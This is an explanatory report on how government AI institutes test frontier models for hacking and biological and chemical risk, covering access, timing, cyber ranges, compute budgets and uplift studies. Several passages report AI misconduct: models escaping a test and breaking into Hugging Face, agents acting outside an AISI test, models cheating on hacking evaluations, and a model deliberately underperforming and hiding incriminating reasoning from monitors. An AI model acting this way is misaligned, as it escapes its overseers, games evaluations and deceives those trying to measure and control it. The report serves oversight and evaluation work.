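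Developers frequently give CAISI models of this kind, according to NIST, and AISI has received them too. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would carry out unauthorised attacks during a hacking exercise. It ran the tests with Astra's hacking classifiers off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the classifiers, which exist to block this sort of behaviour, would have hidden what the model was attempting.

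Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it could do if an attacker got past them, or if a thief stole the model and removed them. It can't show how dangerous the model is in ordinary public use. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers later hacking tests, warns that results with safeguards disabled do not reflect how the models perform when the safeguards are working. A government deciding whether to allow or delay a release would want tests with the safeguards on as well as off.

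Lending such a version is risky for the developer. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anyone who broke into a tester's account for the unprotected version would gain much of that ability. The test can also go wrong. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models with reduced hacking safeguards had escaped from one of its own tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

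A tester may also ask to see the model's written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary, partly because rivals could use the full text to train their own models. The full text can help a tester understand why a model got a particular score. For example, if a model does badly on questions about viruses and its reasoning shows honest attempts with mistakes in the biology, the low score probably reflects its ability, but if it wrote that a high score might delay its release, the score is not a reliable measure of its ability.

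A model's written reasoning has become less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security restrictions. Still, a tester who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning should be less reassured than one who finds nothing suspicious in Sol's.

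Technical information from the developer helps a tester interpret results. It can include the model's training data, the plans for its deployment and safeguards, and the results of the developer's own tests. A high score on chemistry problems means much less if the problems were in the training data, and usually only the developer can check. The developer's test results can also help an institute decide where to start. In early August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. After such a warning, an institute with little time has good reason to test hacking first, though it shouldn't rely entirely on the developer's view of where the danger lies.

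Giving an institute access can put a developer's commercial secrets at risk. Competitors would like to have details of its training data and methods, and people move between institutes and companies. AISI, for example, hired senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Details of the safeguards are also sensitive, because an attacker who knew how a filter worked would have a better chance of getting round it. A company therefore needs to know who at the institute will see the information and whether other parts of government can obtain it.

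The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers learned during training that determine how a model behaves. With a copy on its own computers, an institute could run tests without the company watching. It could also train the model further to see whether dangerous abilities emerge, and study its internal workings for signs of deception. Institutes can already do all of this with open-weight models.

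Developers of closed models have a strong reason to refuse to hand over model weights, because a thief who copied them would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, as Butcher reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). A copy at an institute would give such a country another place to steal the model from. Classified testing may not require a full handover, since a company could install a model on a secure government system and still control the files.

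To test for hacking or weapons knowledge, an institute can probably get most of what it needs from a version of the model that has no safeguards and shows its full reasoning. Access to the weights matters more for finding out whether a model is concealing its abilities, and it will matter even more if written reasoning keeps getting less reliable.

### When to test, and for how long

The model can keep changing until shortly before release. After the main training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. An institute that tests an early version may find it poor at hacking, but later training could make it much better. The institute may also report a weakness in the safeguards that the company has already fixed.

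Testing the final version avoids this problem but leaves little time to act on the results. If an institute finds a way round the safeguards two days before launch, the company may be able to add a filter that stops that particular attack, but it won't have time to retrain the model and will be reluctant to postpone the launch.

Testers also need time to connect their software to the model, find out whether a run failed because of the model or because of their own mistake, and repeat tests to see whether a result holds. Chris Canal, who runs the private testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its launch, but that this had shrunk to as little as five days. If it takes two days to get the software working, that uses about 6% of a five-week period but 40% of a five-day one. Canal was speaking about independent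 testers, so government institutes may get longer, but they face the same launch dates.

GPT-6 Astra had a somewhat longer lead time. OpenAI released it on 3 September, about four weeks after publicly warning about the model's hacking ability. That is close to the 30 days the executive order allows, though developers can also send a model to testers before they know how dangerous it is.

An institute can reduce the problem by testing an early version thoroughly and then repeating the most important tests on the final one. It can also keep testing after the launch, as the American agreements allow. CAISI's tests of models that remained unreleased suggest that testers' access could also depend on what a model can do rather than when the company plans to sell it. This would be especially useful for models that a company's staff already use, because a model can cause harm inside the company before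 any customer sees it.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In 2024 the British and American institutes shared early access to Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their first joint pre-deployment test. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, checked how well its safeguards held, and compared it with its predecessor and with models from OpenAI. Each institute used its own tests, which gave some protection against mistakes because a fault in one team's software was unlikely to appear in the other's.

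Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. They called the findings preliminary because they had worked with limited time and resources. Anthropic could use what the institutes told it privately before publication, but customers had been using the model for four weeks before they could read the results. The institutes published the results of a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, on 18 December.

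Both governments had early access to these models, and neither had to wait for the other to finish testing. In September 2026, the White House asked for a different arrangement.

### The White House asks companies to hold models back from AISI

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved members of Project Glasswing. It had not given the model to AISI for testing, although similar American organisations had received it. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. In its announcement, Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

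Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) connected the request to these launches.

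A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review new models first so it could secure American systems before the models went to partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some force, because defenders who get a model early can repair their systems first. But AISI wanted to test the model, and its findings could have helped American defenders as well as British ones. Making AISI wait protects American networks only if AISI might leak the model, misuse it or let someone steal it. In the reported comments, the official did not accuse AISI of any of these.

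The claim about a long-standing policy is harder to assess. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, but AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Both cases could fit a single policy if American testers had finished testing Astra but not Mythos 5.1. Even so, AISI had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, so practice had changed.

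AISI can still test a model as an ordinary customer once it is on general sale, but without the special access it needs to measure the model's full ability. It could not test Mythos 5.1 even as a customer, because Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations.

The companies had good reason to take the September request seriously, since they could not rule out export restrictions if they ignored it. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect banned foreign users from both. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to stagger a release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said the voluntary framework promised in the executive order did not yet exist, and comments that working with the government on a launch "doesn’t seem all that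 voluntary".

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model. The news had already raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future, as Ruberry noted in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied the Trump administration to change its mind.

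It did so within weeks, according to a Telegraph report on 11 October. Butcher, drawing on that report, wrote that the administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment when Reuters covered the story, which The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reports did not make clear whether American testers would still expect to test models first.

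AISI has since published results for a newer OpenAI model. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed its hardest simulated network attack, in tests with their hacking safeguards disabled (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI was therefore giving AISI more access than ordinary customers get, though this doesn't establish that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. All the models tested came from OpenAI. In the same report, AISI said it expected to test other companies' models in future, but the results don't show whether Anthropic has resumed sending it models before launch.

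British access to American models now depends on the American government as well as on the companies. Parliament could pass a law requiring developers that sell in Britain to submit their models for testing, but if American export controls forbade a company to comply, it could not sell in Britain without breaking one country's law. It might then launch later in Britain, or not at all.

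## Testing what a model can do in hacking

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability in several ways, some much closer to a real attack than others. The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It then moved to small hacking puzzles and later to simulated attacks on company networks, because models kept getting too good for the easier tests.

### From quiz questions to simulated networks

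The simplest test is a list of questions. AISI describes a method in which testers ask a model hundreds of questions and a program scores the answers. This is quick and can show early on that a model lacks basic knowledge of computer security. But a high score shows only that the model knows what a good student would know. The questions don't test whether it can try something, read the error message and try something else, which hacking also requires.

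Capture-the-flag tasks test whether a model can break into a computer system. The model gets a command line and a small system with a weakness, and must break in to find hidden text called the flag. Marking is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. AISI has 96 of these tasks, which it calls its narrow suite, and uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the 70 consist of 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience and 8 for experts with more than ten.

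These tasks test one skill at a time, and they make it clear to the model that there is a weakness to find. A captured flag isn't always proof of skill, because AISI has found models cheating in all its hacking evaluations.

Some tests use real flaws instead of invented ones. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser and records how far it gets towards exploiting each one. It is a good test of whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, but not of whether the model could have found the flaw.

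The most realistic tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testers give the model a standard set of security tools, leave it to work alone and record which of nine milestones it reaches. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment.

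A cyber range shows whether a model can keep a long plan going, recover from its mistakes and use what it found hours earlier. But when a model gets stuck, the score doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing.

The Last Ones is also easier than many real networks. AISI deliberately built a route through it, nobody defends it, and the model loses no points for setting off alarms. A model could set them off for hours and still get full marks, whereas security staff at a well-run company might cut it off early.

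### Elicitation and the computing budget

Elicitation includes work on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, returns the results of each command and helps it keep track of long tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes how two weeks of concentrated work on one model's instructions, tools and scaffold raised its success rate on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing budget that a basic version needed. Some private testers now get only five days with a model before launch.

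The computing budget makes an even bigger difference. Testers usually set it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each command, result and line of reasoning uses some, and the run ends when the budget is gone. A limit keeps tests affordable and makes models easier to compare. The limit used to matter little, because older models soon got stuck and extra tokens didn't help them.

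By early 2026, AISI and Irregular, a private company that tests models for hacking ability, had let recent models use many more tokens than testers normally allow. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

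AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. A gain that takes an extra 2 million tokens when the budget is 2 million may therefore take an extra 25 million when the budget is 25 million.

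These tests are cheap for a government. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If that average held for all 96 tasks, five attempts at each would cost about $4,800. Testers' time is probably scarcer than money, because someone has to keep the runs going and check what the model did.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each task with the time the task takes skilled people. Tasks that took people ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones governments care about most. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

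Extra computing doesn't help with every task. On a set of health questions, the models AISI tested stopped improving within the usual computing budget. Extra computing does help with hacking, because a model can try an attack, see whether it worked and try again if it didn't. Governments should therefore be especially wary of a low hacking score from a test with a small budget. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets to see whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out.

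### Measuring ability in human hours

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were, so AISI also expresses a model's ability as a length of time, using a method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. AISI first estimates how long each capture-the-flag task would take a human expert. It then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve drops to a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

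AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in AISI's test suite and the model could use 2.5 million tokens on each. This 16-minute time horizon is only an average, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily do others that people find hard.

In the December 2025 report, AISI found that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It estimated an upper bound of roughly eight months for the doubling time, so growth could have been faster.

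In February 2026, AISI revised the figure and estimated that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained the estimate that May. In their April letter to business leaders, ministers had quoted a doubling time of four months.

These differences in doubling time compound. Over two years, doubling every eight months gives three doublings and multiplies task length by 8, while doubling every four months gives six and multiplies it by 64. A model that could manage ten-minute tasks would progress to tasks of 80 minutes in the first case and nearly eleven hours in the second. AISI's own figure of 4.7 months gives a factor of about 34, so the ministers' rounding to four months would nearly double the two-year forecast.

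Other researchers have found similar rates. METR's results imply that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024 in a study with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Because these groups used different tasks, their rough agreement is better evidence than any single estimate.

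AISI's estimate has several weaknesses. The institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. The choice of models matters less, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

A more serious problem is that the tasks are too easy for the best models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Both models did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted, but neither failed often enough for AISI to measure the full extent of its ability, so AISI couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun.

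The computing budget also affects these estimates. For the best models in mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May, so the 14-hour figure is probably partly extrapolated. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months.

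The doubling time is a useful sign that last year's test results are out of date, but it does not reliably predict when a model will reach a particular level of hacking ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of ten runs

As late as December 2025, AISI reported that models struggled with realistic multi-step attacks. On one cyber range, it divided the attack into nine stages and tested models separately on the first three. Models could increasingly complete the easiest of these, but rarely the other two. The best models solved apprentice-level puzzles about half the time.

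Four months later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model had been able to solve before April 2025. It also completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

That average combines three complete runs with seven incomplete ones. The complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview took in total, so the incomplete runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. Most of the improvement came from the runs in which Mythos Preview got past the point where it usually stopped and finished.

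Three successes in ten runs don't establish that the true success rate is 30%. A coin that lands heads half the time will quite often give three heads in ten throws. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true rates are reasonably compatible with a small number of trials. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

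With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or roughly 11% to 60%.

This uncertainty hardly matters for some decisions, because an attacker can try again. In five attempts, an attacker would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once if the true success rate were 11%, and about an 83% chance if it were 30%. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that a failed attack alerts nobody, which is plausible only for a poorly monitored network.

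The uncertainty matters more when comparing models. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, compared with three for the first version. The 95% interval for the newer result is 31% to 83%, which overlaps widely with the interval for the first, so the difference could easily be luck. Cooling Tower provides better evidence of improvement, because the first version never completed it and the newer one did in three of ten runs. Together, the results suggest that the model improved after AISI first tested it.

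GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, also in three of ten runs. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a developer can't assume that a model is harmless just because nobody trained it to hack.

Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch had not caused a catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* noted in June 2026. This is a fair reminder that test scores don't predict damage. Attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and GPT-5.5's safeguards may have stopped some of them. But we can infer little about the longer run from a couple of quiet months after a launch. By November, the number of AI-assisted attacks reaching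 the NCSC had risen sharply.

### GPT-6 Astra and a harder range

The Last Ones soon became so easy for the best models that it could no longer distinguish between them. AISI consulted the NCSC and built a series of harder ranges. The most difficult so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route through it, so a model has to find its own way in. This answers one of the main objections to the earlier range.

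GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all twelve of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed eleven, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that AISI ran for comparison, failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 100% for the success rate, and the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be due to chance.

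The table gives AISI's results on its three named ranges, leaving out the unfinished run. I calculated nothing for models that failed every time.

| Model | Range | Runs completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
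| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even a small criminal group could afford that. But the test made the attack easier than it might have been in reality, because no security team was watching the network, a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and AISI had turned off the models' hacking safeguards.

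In separate tests, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company Irregular reported that the model succeeded in every individual task on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85% respectively. On tasks about avoiding detection, the two models were almost level, at 52% and 51%. A range without defenders doesn't measure this skill, so Astra's advantage over older models may be smaller on a monitored network.

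Irregular also found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, although OpenAI had concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems". Both findings can be true, because testers have no common scale for how well protected a system is. Outsiders can't compare the threshold in the NSA's benchmark with AISI's scores, because the benchmark is classified.

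AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AISI had paused its most dangerous hacking tests after agents acted outside one of them, and said on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In response to the December results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

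### Models that institutes test only after release

Institutes have tested several Chinese open-weight models only after their public release. CAISI has published a series of these tests, which show how far the models are behind American ones and how much the measured gap depends on the method.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the model scored 40%, the same as the older Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 and well below the 73.5% of OpenAI's GPT-5. It came closer to GPT-5 on another hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench, where it scored 50.5% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%.

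The following April, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It ran the model on hardware it rented and chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly. From a sample of tasks, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek would score 32% on a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

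CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method borrowed from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time.

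CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested about two months. AISI later put the gap at five months on its hacking puzzles. The two institutes' figures differ partly because CAISI's covers five subjects and AISI's covers only one. CAISI also used a budget of about a million tokens for its hacking tasks, counted by a weighted formula, and a larger budget might have changed the comparison.

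The two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, and the institutes published a preliminary assessment on 23 July. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten runs, which is compatible with a true rate between 2% and 40%. On ExploitBench, it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

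Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot later published the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Within months of Mythos Preview becoming the first model to complete The Last Ones, anyone with suitable hardware could download a model that had also completed it at least once.

### How long the lead lasts

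In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It based the new estimate mainly on GLM-5.2, released in June. That model matched Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February) on the puzzles but only Claude Opus 4.5 (released the previous November) on the ranges. AISI has fewer ranges than puzzles and gave the ranges less weight. It also made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability, so the true gap could be slightly smaller.

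Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the weakest of the four on The Last Ones, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude attempt.

The July estimate came too early to show whether open-weight models would catch up with the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, but they later did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the newer Moonshot model did about as well as Anthropic's best from June on three ranges with stronger security. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Mythos 5, and in November it released the weights for anyone to download. The American government had briefly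 kept Mythos 5 from foreign users in June.

Testing closed models before release can't prevent this, but it can help defenders prepare. If AISI finds in March that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of network, companies with such networks know that an open-weight model may be able to do the same by the autumn. They then have some months to repair their systems, so a test is most useful when its results let them start early. If a result comes out a month after the closed model's release, defenders lose one month of a lead of four to seven months. Giving trusted partners the model a month before release would give them five to eight months.

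For an open-weight model, the time before the weights come out matters much more. A developer can add filters to a closed model after launch, ban users who misuse it or withdraw it. Once people have copies of an open-weight model, the developer can do none of this, and anyone can remove its refusal training. The week between Kimi K3's launch and the institutes' assessment was a chance to warn Moonshot and the public while the weights were still private. But the way Moonshot hosted the model meant the institutes could run only a few of their tests, and they had no power to delay the release.

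Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one with hacking ability similar to GPT-6 Astra's will appear between early January and early April 2027.

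## Testing biological and chemical help, safeguards and the model's own conduct

The American executive order's benchmark covers only hacking, but AI institutes also test for dangers that a cyber agency has little reason to study. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, how hard it is to get past the safeguards against this, and whether the model follows the rules when it works on its own. These results are harder to interpret than hacking results. Testers can have a model break into a simulated network, which is close to the harmful act, but they will not let a volunteer make a real pathogen to check whether the model's advice works.

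### Biological and chemical help

AISI has two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as designing experiments and laboratory techniques. AISI also gave the questions to people with PhDs or similar professional experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024. By late 2025, AISI found that the best model scored about 60% higher than the biologists, or roughly 61% of the marks. Models improved later in chemistry than in biology but were catching up quickly.

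Some of the questions are about fixing an experiment that has gone wrong. Biologists scored 44% on these, and the best models scored a little over 80%. AISI also shows models photographs of problems a beginner might have in the lab, such as a contaminated dish. Models overtook the experts on these in mid-2025, about a year after doing so on written questions.

In a harder test, the model has to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Other AI models score each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means that it lacks something essential. AISI checked some of the protocols in a laboratory to see whether the scores were reliable. Models began to write workable protocols in late 2024.

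These tests don't involve the people who would use the model, so AISI also asked two groups of non-experts to write protocols for a difficult virology procedure, one group with a frontier model and the other with only the internet. The group with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Because odds are not probabilities, its success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with the model would have.

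A model's ability to write good instructions does not show that a person could carry them out. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do, as METR (2026) explained.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off. Participants had to work out for themselves how to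 do five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Only four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work, though. In growing cells, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. People with models also got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that having AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

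The trial was too small to settle whether models helped. Its designers had expected about 19% of participants to finish without models and 40% with them, but far fewer did. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all.

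Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why models that did well on questions gave beginners little help. Experts write the questions in technical language, and they can recognise a bad answer and ask again, which a beginner may not be able to do. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and participants with models requested the correct materials no more often than those without. Much of the work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the people with models never gave one a photograph, even though models had become good at interpreting them.

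The participants were given a laboratory and materials, both of which an attacker would have to obtain. But a determined attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks or already have some training, and the models have improved greatly since the study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes the evidence on laboratory help as mixed. It also cites work in which frontier models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus.

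The benefit is much clearer on tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on difficult biology problems and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This multiple may partly reflect a low starting point, since a rise from 5% to 21% would produce about the same figure. But the novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices could have got more out of them.

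A model can also give expert-quality instructions without making an attack plan much better than one based on public sources. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study that Amazon ran before releasing a model. People with a little scientific education wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts marked the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some of the instructions were as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material benefit only for radiological attacks. Nobody tried to carry out any of the plans, and Amazon had a commercial interest in the result. The study is still useful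 because it covers chemical weapons, which most of these comparisons leave out.

AISI has been more positive about laboratory help. It reported in December 2025 that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell-growing task and didn't find it. Even where the pattern exists, the reason may be that people who ask a model more questions are more diligent. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, went further and said AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". AISI's protocol study supports a claim about writing instructions, but the government had published much less evidence about carrying them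 out.

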